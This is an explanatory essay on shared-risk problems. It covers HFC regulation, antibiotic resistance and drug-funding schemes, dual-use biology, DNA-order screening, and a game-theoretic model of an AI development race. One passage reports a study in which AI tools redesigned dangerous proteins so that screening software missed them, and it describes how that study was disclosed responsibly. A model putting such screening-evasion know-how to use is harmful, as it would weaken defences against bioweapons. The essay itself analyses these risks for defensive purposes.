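HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming. A tonne of HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, warms the planet about 1,500 times as much over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The switch still helped the climate, because CFC-12 causes several times as much warming as HFC-134a. NOAA estimates that the treaty will have avoided 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, but only compared with an extreme scenario in which emissions grew by 3 to 3.5% every year. As more people bought air conditioners, though, HFCs threatened to undo part of the gain.

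In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the treaty to cut HFC consumption by 80% or more by 2047. If countries carry it out in full, the amendment should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. American chemical companies supported it, partly because they already had new refrigerants to sell. (Some of these break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent chemical whose long-term effects scientists are still studying.)

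Funding for developing countries is shrinking. EIA estimated that they would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, as KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports. The parties settled on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and almost half of it is left over from earlier years. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, also don't match what scientists find in the atmosphere.

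### Why carbon dioxide is harder

The Kigali Amendment shows that governments can agree to cut a greenhouse gas when the other conditions are right. Most of those conditions are missing for carbon dioxide. CFCs were a minor ingredient, and refrigerators still work with a different fluid. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and their emissions come from billions of engines, boilers and furnaces. The companies and countries that sell these fuels generally can't expect to profit from replacing them, as DuPont could with CFCs.

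A ban on trade with outsiders would also be much harder to threaten, because almost every product takes energy to make. The European Union now puts a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, a narrow version of the same idea. Paying poorer countries to switch costs far more as well. The Multilateral Fund could do its work with a few hundred million dollars a year. In 2024, rich countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in developing countries, many of which called the sum far too little.

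The case for copying Montreal anyway rests on the history of the substitutes. Before 1987 industry said that replacing CFCs would be slow and expensive, but it became cheap after governments committed themselves. The cost of solar power also fell, by about 90% in little more than a decade, after governments in Germany, China and elsewhere subsidised it. So policy can help produce affordable substitutes. But in 1987 a government could promise to halve its CFC use knowing that it could start with spray cans. Making cement or flying across an ocean without emitting carbon dioxide still costs much more than the usual way, and the countries that pay the extra cost share the benefit with everyone else.

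## Antibiotics and resistance

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them growing, but each use also favours the bacteria that can survive the drug, so over time it works less well for everybody. A patient who goes without an antibiotic is therefore in much the same position as a country that cuts its carbon emissions, because others share the benefit.

The benefit of antibiotics has been very large. In the United States, deaths from infectious disease fell by about 3% a year between 1900 and 1937, mainly because of cleaner water and better living conditions. From 1938 to 1952 they fell by about 8% a year, according to a 1999 study by Gregory Armstrong and colleagues. Sulfa drugs, the first widely used medicines against bacteria, arrived in the late 1930s and penicillin in the 1940s. Living conditions were still improving, so the drugs weren't responsible for the whole decline. But in 2010 the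 economist Seema Jayachandran and her colleagues compared diseases that sulfa drugs could treat with those they couldn't, and concluded that the drugs had reduced deaths of women in childbirth by 24 to 36% and deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32%.

### Fleming's warning

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. He imagined a man who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little to kill the streptococci. The surviving bacteria become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works against them.

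Resistance was already spreading. Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin at one London hospital rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Fleming was wrong about some details. The streptococcus behind most bacterial sore throats still isn't resistant to penicillin, and full doses encourage resistance in other bacteria too. But he foresaw the general problem before most people had taken an antibiotic, so a lack of foresight can't explain what followed.

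### How bacteria become resistant

Suppose one in a million of the bacteria in a patient's gut has a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. A course of the drug kills 99.9% of the others and none of the resistant ones. The survivors multiply to fill the empty space, and now about one in a thousand is resistant. After a second course, about half are resistant.

The patient may not notice, because these bacteria weren't making her ill. But they can cause an infection later, or spread to other people. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species on small loops of DNA called plasmids. One plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs, so heavy use of one drug can make another less effective.

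Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth a little. If people stop using a drug, the bacteria it can kill may therefore become more common again. This tends to happen slowly, and further mutations can remove the growth disadvantage.

### Who gains from a prescription and who pays

A doctor often can't tell whether bacteria or a virus caused a sore throat, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. A prescription might help, costs little, and avoids an argument with the patient. A farmer who gives antibiotics to crowded pigs loses fewer of them to disease. If his competitors use them and he doesn't, they can sell pork for less.

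In this invented example, the shared cost is the harm that one course does by making the drug less effective for everyone:

| | Mild sore throat | Blood infection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit to the patient | £30 | £5,000 |
| Price and side effects | £10 | £10 |
| Shared cost | £40 | £40 |
| Net result for the patient alone | +£20 | +£4,990 |
| Net result for everyone | −£20 | +£4,950 |

If ten million people each take one course of antibiotics a year for a sore throat, each gains £20 from their own course but loses £40 because all the courses together make the drugs less effective. Each would be £20 better off if nobody took antibiotics for sore throats. But a person who alone refuses a course gives up £20 and saves herself only 0.0004 pence. A general ban would be a very bad solution, because a patient with a blood infection should take the drug even when the loss to everyone else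 is counted.

Antibiotic use resembles an arms race, but with ten million players instead of two. The fishers of Alanya managed a shared resource by watching each other's boats, but patients can't monitor each other this way. Governments can set rules for them instead, and this has worked for farmers. In 1995, Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to chickens to make them grow faster. In one common gut bacterium from Danish chickens, the share resistant to drugs of this type fell from 73% that year to 6% in 2000. Because the ban applied to all Danish farmers, those who gave up avoparcin didn't have to worry about competing with neighbours who still used it.

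Progress in human medicine has been less clear. Between 2019 and 2025 the English health service reduced its antibiotic use by 10.7%, but resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8%, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025*. The reduction may still have helped. An ageing population gets more infections of every kind, and nobody knows how many resistant ones there would have been if use had stayed the same.

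### How many people die

The best-known estimates of deaths from resistance come from the Global Burden of Disease project, an international collaboration that estimates deaths by cause. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) estimates that 1.27 million deaths were attributable to resistance, meaning that these people would have lived if the usual drugs had worked against their infections. A total of 4.95 million deaths were associated with resistance. This count includes the first group and people whose resistant infections might have killed them even if the drugs had worked.

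The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from about 0.9 to 1.7 million for attributable deaths and from 3.6 to 6.6 million for associated deaths. They draw on 471 million records but rely on models for places with no data.

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.14 million deaths were attributable to resistance in 2021 and projects 1.91 million in 2050. It projects that deaths associated with resistance will rise from 4.71 million to 8.22 million over the same period. Ageing matters a great deal, because deaths linked to resistance have fallen by more than half since 1990 among children under five but have risen by 80% among people over 70 (*The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*). The projection extends past trends, so it could miss a dangerous new strain or a very good new drug. It is still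 more credible than the often repeated forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050, which comes from a British review begun in 2014 and rests on rough scenarios.

Naghavi and colleagues also estimate that a steady supply of new drugs against one important group of bacteria would prevent about 11 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050. They estimate that better care for infections and better access to antibiotics would prevent about 92 million deaths, though this figure includes deaths from infections that aren't resistant. Many people still die because they can't get an ordinary antibiotic, so reducing antibiotic use everywhere would be the wrong goal.

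The World Health Organization (WHO) found in its 2025 surveillance report that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). This may overstate resistance among infections in general, because doctors are more likely to send a sample to a laboratory when the first treatment has failed. Pharmaphorum's *WHO sounds alarm over rising tide of antibiotic resistance* reports that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in over 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations the WHO monitors. The data came from 104 countries, with large gaps in Africa, the Americas and parts of Asia, according to AMR Insights' *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025).

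### Why a good new antibiotic earns so little

A new antibiotic can cure infections that have become resistant to older ones. Doctors should keep it for those infections, so that bacteria have fewer chances to adapt to it. But a company paid by the dose then sells very few doses. It could sell more by encouraging doctors to use the drug freely, which would make bacteria resistant to it sooner.

The market for new antibiotics fails mainly for drugs that doctors ought to save for serious resistant infections. Fortier and Gold, in *Beating Antibiotic Resistance Takes New Policies, Not Just New Drugs*, give the examples of Achaogen and Melinta, which both brought such drugs to market and went bankrupt. Achaogen won US approval for its drug in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Companies can still do well with drugs for common infections. In March 2025, US regulators approved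 GSK's gepotidacin, a new type of pill for urinary infections, which affect millions of women every year.

### Paying for a drug that stays on the shelf

A government can instead pay a fixed fee each year for access to an antibiotic, no matter how little of it doctors use. The UK began doing this in July 2022 with two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First two antimicrobial drugs funded by NHS subscription payment scheme* reports that about 1,700 patients a year would be eligible for them. The fee was at most £10 million a year for up to ten years, according to GeneOnline's *UK Launches World-First Program With Two Antimicrobial Drugs to Counter Superbugs*.

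The pilot showed that a health service can price such a contract and get companies to sign it. It couldn't show whether the payments lead to new drugs, because both drugs in the pilot were already on the market. Setting the price was difficult. Woods and colleagues, who estimated the health benefits, call the results "highly uncertain", partly because they had to decide what counted as acceptable use of the drugs.

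The UK then opened a larger scheme with a budget of £100 million a year (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*). In England it pays between £5 million and £20 million a year for each drug, depending on how an expert panel scores it. The scheme also requires companies to stop linking their sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales (NHS England, *Antimicrobial products subscription model*). The contracts were due to start in April 2026, but that June a health minister said the awards would probably come in November and the contracts would begin in early 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Antimicrobials*, 2026).

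Britain buys only a few per cent of the world's medicines, so companies are waiting for the United States to offer similar contracts. The PASTEUR Act would set aside $6 billion for them, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2026). Each drug would earn between $75 million and $300 million a year. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times, but neither full chamber had voted on it as of February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. Its sponsors introduced a new Senate version in June.

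The European Union moved faster, adopting a reform in November 2026 that lets member states buy antibiotics jointly by subscription. The reform also gives the maker of an important new antibiotic a voucher to delay competition for a different medicine, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*. The voucher could be worth a lot to a company with a bestselling drug, but the people who pay for that drug will bear the cost.

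Bennet's office cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that spending $63 billion a year worldwide on antibiotic research and access would bring benefits of $1.7 trillion a year, or about $27 for each dollar spent. Even if the true return is much lower, the spending looks worthwhile for the world. But a drug developed with American money also helps patients in France and India, so each government has some reason to wait for another to pay.

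Subscriptions would also do little to reduce overuse. They remove a company's reason to push a new drug, but nearly all the antibiotics people and animals take are old and cheap, and doctors and farmers would still have the same reasons to use them.

### Can discovery outrun resistance?

Optimists can point out that medicine has coped with resistance for eighty years, largely because chemists kept finding new drugs. If they find them fast enough, it may not matter much that each one eventually stops working. Suppose faster discovery cuts the shared cost of a course in the example above from £40 to £15. The patient with the sore throat still gains £20, which is now more than the cost to everyone, so taking the drug makes sense.

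AI has made the search for new antibiotics faster. In August 2025, James Collins and his team at MIT published two new compounds that they had designed with generative AI. NG1 kills drug-resistant gonorrhoea, and DN1 kills MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. Both cleared infections in mice but are still years from use in patients, according to eWeek's *MIT's Antibiotics Breakthrough*. The models generated several hundred candidates, and a manufacturer managed to make 24 of them, of which seven worked against bacteria. Collins told Fierce Biotech (*Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom*) that 10 to 15 new antibiotics would put the world in a much better position, and that a government or a rich donor could afford them.

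In October 2026 Radical Numerics, a Californian start-up, announced that doctors had treated a patient with phages (viruses that infect bacteria) after its AI model had redesigned the part that attaches to the bacteria. The patient had an *E. coli* infection that antibiotics and the available natural phages had failed to stop. The new phages killed the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company hasn't said what happened to the patient, and no independent scientists have reviewed the work (IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?*).

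AI has shortened the early stages of the search for new antibiotics. Human trials still take years and account for much of the cost, and most compounds that work in mice fail at this stage. A drug that passes these trials would then face the same market that bankrupted Achaogen.

Faster discovery also does not change the patient's incentive, because she gains £20 whether the shared cost is £40 or £15. If people expect replacements, they may become less careful with antibiotics. Suppose each antibiotic stays useful for 30 years and a new one arrives every ten, so that doctors always have three. If people use them so freely that each lasts only 15 years, chemists have to find a new one every five years to keep three available.

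Narrower treatments could help more. A phage attacks only a few strains, so it doesn't select for resistance in the other bacteria in the body. Fast tests can directly reduce the incentive to take antibiotics, since a patient who learns within minutes that she has a virus has nothing to gain from one. In 2024 an £8 million British prize went to a test that detects a bacterial urinary infection in 15 minutes and identifies a suitable drug in 45. But such a test can easily cost more than the pills, and the clinic that pays for it gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

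## Biotechnology that can cure or cause epidemics

People who overuse antibiotics make infections more dangerous without meaning to. Biology can also help people who want to cause harm, because much of the knowledge needed to stop an epidemic is dual-use, meaning that it would also help someone start one. The Soviet Union, for example, did a great deal to eradicate smallpox while also turning it into a weapon.

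### Smallpox as a disease and as a weapon

Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it, and the Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. From 1967 health workers relied less on vaccinating everyone and more on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The benefit has lasted because smallpox had no animal host in which to survive and return, whereas antibiotics become less effective as bacteria adapt to them.

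In the same years, the Soviet military was preparing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the weapons organisation Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. He said the military had stockpiled tonnes of the virus, using a strain that Soviet doctors had brought back from India while helping to fight the disease there. Nobody has independently confirmed all of his claims, but other defectors and later Russian officials agreed that a large weapons programme existed. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and children grew up without immunity.

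The Soviet programme was illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans countries from developing, making or storing these weapons. The Soviet Union was even one of the three governments entrusted with the treaty's official records. But the treaty has no inspectors, and satellites can count missile silos but not show what is growing inside a laboratory. The programme expanded after 1975 and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and no Russian leader admitted the truth until 1992.

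The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. According to Alibek, Soviet officials assumed that this was a lie, and they had no way to find out because the treaty did not provide for inspections. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add them. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating and expose military and commercial secrets. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant need many of the same skills and machines, so an inspector would have to look very closely to tell them apart.

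### If a few people could cause an epidemic

The Soviet programme required the resources of a superpower. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It then killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo underground. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if technology made biological attacks much easier.

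Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. Real ones need material that is very difficult to produce, but physicists in 1933 could not have known that. If anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a government could hardly have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it. It also could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

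The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

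Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

A weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilization if it does enough harm. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to build a small nuclear bomb. Terrorists might destroy some cities, but most cities would probably survive. If those five people could instead make a disease that killed billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization. This is why biology particularly worries Bostrom.

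Changing people's minds would help less than one might expect. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, there are about 8,000 of them in the world. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation, but suppose the number is between one and 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of them not to attack would then lower the chance of devastation by only about 8%, because the remaining 4,000 would probably still be enough. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5 or 10%.

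### Bostrom's remedies and their cost

Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would need two things the world lacks. One is policing good enough to stop almost any attack while the attacker is still preparing it. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that sends its recordings to the cloud. Software would flag suspicious behaviour for officers to check. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output.

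The other is global governance strong enough to make every state take part, since an epidemic could start in a single country that refused to watch its citizens. Bostrom also thinks the world may have to prepare before it sees the danger, because a harmful discovery could spread online in hours, while a surveillance system would take years to build.

He admits that the same tools could protect a dictator from rebellion, and he shares Assadi's worry that a world government could go bad and stay that way. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also suggests narrower measures for biology, such as background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else.

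Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovers a biological weapon so powerful that a single use could kill billions, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out. Critics sometimes miss this condition, which makes the strength of the case for mass surveillance depend on how likely such a discovery is.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) doubts that anyone can test this hypothesis. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such discoveries are extremely unlikely even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Both are claims about every technology that people might ever invent, so no experiment can settle either one. A technology's danger also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building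 codes. Nielsen still takes the hypothesis seriously, because fire and nuclear weapons would both have seemed implausible to people who didn't understand the science behind them.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Aum Shinrikyo's failure gives his doubt some support, though a case from the 1990s is weak evidence of how hard such an attack will be in the 2030s.

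Others object mainly to the remedy. Nielsen sums it up as "the bad news is you now live under Big Brother" and suspects there are other solutions. He suggests trying to design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while giving strong guarantees of liberty, but he doesn't yet know how. Heavy policing might also create more of the embittered people the police are looking for.

The Soviet case is also a problem for the policing half of the remedy, because the Soviet Union watched its citizens more closely than almost any other state while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Bostrom accepts that domestic surveillance does little about dangerous governments and might even make them worse. He proposes global governance to deal with them, but that seems much further off than domestic surveillance, since governments couldn't agree on inspections for the existing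 bioweapons treaty.

### Whether defence can catch up

Bostrom's argument is strongest if attackers keep their advantage as technology improves. The offence-defence balance compares the cost of attacking with a technology with the cost of protecting against the attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this balance can change simply because both sides spend more.

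Their simplest example is a border wall. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the enemy can go around it, so extending it along the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful.

They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D of them at random. As long as neither side has found them all, the number that only the attacker knows about is on average

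A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. So as both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, this pattern arises if a fully defended point is safe, a defender with enough money can defend every point, a defender who spends less leaves gaps that the attacker can use, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions and leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

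If defence means having a vaccine for each possible germ, it probably doesn't meet them either, because there are far too many possible germs. General protections such as good masks and clean indoor air look more promising, because they work against nearly anything that spreads through the air, and the number of people and buildings to cover is finite. Covering them all would be expensive, but more spending would at least bring coverage closer to complete.

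Several authors think attackers have the advantage in biology today. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes biotechnology as particularly favourable to attackers, and points out that even a very good AI model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had helped to create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that finds attackers currently have the advantage, which is weak evidence for such an important claim, and warns that AI may increase that advantage.

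*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) asks whether publishing a given piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. It cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing software code helps defenders because programmers can fix the flaws people find. Nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system as quickly as a flaw in code, so the case for publishing is weaker in biology.

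Growth also helps defenders only if they spend the money on defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that neglect cybersecurity, and governments have often neglected pandemic preparation after an outbreak ended.

### Asilomar and mirror bacteria

Scientists have sometimes held back from dangerous work before a government made them. In 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or drug resistance. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk, but to hold off on the most dangerous kinds. In 1976 the US government turned the agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.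 It relaxed the rules over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

The pause succeeded, but it was easy to keep because it was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the scientists expected to resume their work. The meeting's organisers limited it to accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, although Soviet scientists attended and their government was secretly starting to use the new methods in its weapons programme.

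In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists asked for a lasting restriction on creating mirror bacteria. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to it. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might fail to respond too. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat at first, but the group thought a sufficiently robust one could still survive outside the laboratory and perhaps thrive there, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains.

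Nobody can make such an organism yet, and the group thought doing so was at least a decade away. Several members had considered it a long-term goal. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was working on a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb. The group asked other researchers to stop too, and funders to say publicly that they wouldn't pay for the work.

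Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refused to support attempts to make mirror organisms. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass called for laws to prevent anyone from making them. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that making them could be catastrophic. In July the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life anywhere. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem, according to the news site KZ24. Most of these proposals would still allow work on single mirror molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

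The danger is uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. KZ24 notes that British government advisers think the reversed structure might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. But the argument for stopping doesn't require much certainty, because no company sells a product made by mirror bacteria, and a country that gives them up loses little even if others carry on. CFC producers had far more to lose in 1987. Stopping will be harder if the work gets cheap, because a foundation's refusal to fund it only stops people who need the foundation's money.

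### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies that make it. Scientists can now build some viruses from synthetic DNA, so checking these companies' orders is a useful way to look for attempts to make dangerous viruses. Many of the companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which companies founded in 2009, have promised to do both. The consortium says its members make about 80% of the world's commercial supply of synthetic DNA.

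That doesn't remove 80% of the risk, because a person with bad intentions can choose the supplier. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so a careful company can lose customers to a careless one. A legal requirement would solve this problem, just as Denmark's ban on avoparcin protected farmers who gave it up.

Governments have been slow to require screening. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that this policy be replaced within 90 days, but his administration missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union. At the end of 2025, most screening still depended on companies' promises.

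In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software no longer recognised many of them. Before publishing, they told the software's makers and government officials. The makers updated their programs, which then caught on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. It also withheld some details from the paper and had an independent organisation decide who could see them.

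This worked because screening programs are software, which the defenders could fix before the public learned of the flaw. The remaining 3% is a reason to keep checking customers as well as sequences.

### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these tests can't measure the practical skill that laboratory work also takes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use in gene therapy. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also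 use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

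The main result can't rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis they designed afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

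The trial may also have been easier than real life, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate steps into a single project. It may have been harder because they had only eight weeks. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what they were looking at. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so practice at asking questions might have helped more than heavier use.

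The models in the trial are now old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so most of the newer evidence comes from developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift claim is consistent with the trial, because a well-resourced group already has the practical skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

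### What AI adds to defence

AI can help detect outbreaks. On 31 December 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot, whose software reads news reports and airline data, warned its customers about unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. But ProMED, an email service run by human experts, had sent a warning the day before. Early detection is very valuable when governments act on it. If cases double every three days, a government that responds nine days sooner faces an eighth as many cases. In early 2020, most governments waited weeks to act after they were warned.

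AI may also help with vaccines. In 2023 Nicole Thadani and colleagues published a model called EVEscape that predicts which mutations will help a virus avoid people's antibodies. It identified many of the mutations that later appeared in the COVID-19 virus, using only information from before the pandemic. Manufacturers could use such predictions to prepare vaccines for a new variant before it spreads.

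Vaccine design was already quick, though. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so an instant design would have saved only two days. AI could save much more time if researchers used it to develop and test vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak.

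This work would need funding between epidemics, when few people are asking for it. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines saved 14 to 20 million lives in their first year. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna makes.

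## The race to build more capable AI

Biologists could agree not to create mirror bacteria because nobody was selling them. AI developers give up much more by waiting, because they have customers, investors and rivals a few months behind them. Several leaders of AI companies nevertheless said in 2026 that the technology was advancing too fast, and some companies slowed down for a few weeks. Whether they could slow down for longer depends largely on what their rivals would do.

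### How a race makes everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

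A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In an example with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of two teams knows its own skill or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. Since a win is worth about 0.8 to it, it gains roughly 0.008. Its AI also becomes 1 percentage point more likely to fail, but this matters only if it wins, so it loses about 0.01 × 50%, or 0.005. The team gains more than it loses by cutting safety, and the other team has the same reason to cut. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and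 the loss are equal. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%.

For n teams, the safety level at which nobody wants to change is

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
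|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A team in a field of five is therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while a little extra speed helps it as much as it would with fewer rivals. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer because they fear losing less.

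In every row, knowing how skilled teams are raises the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Against a less hostile rival (e = 0.5), it would choose 0.6.

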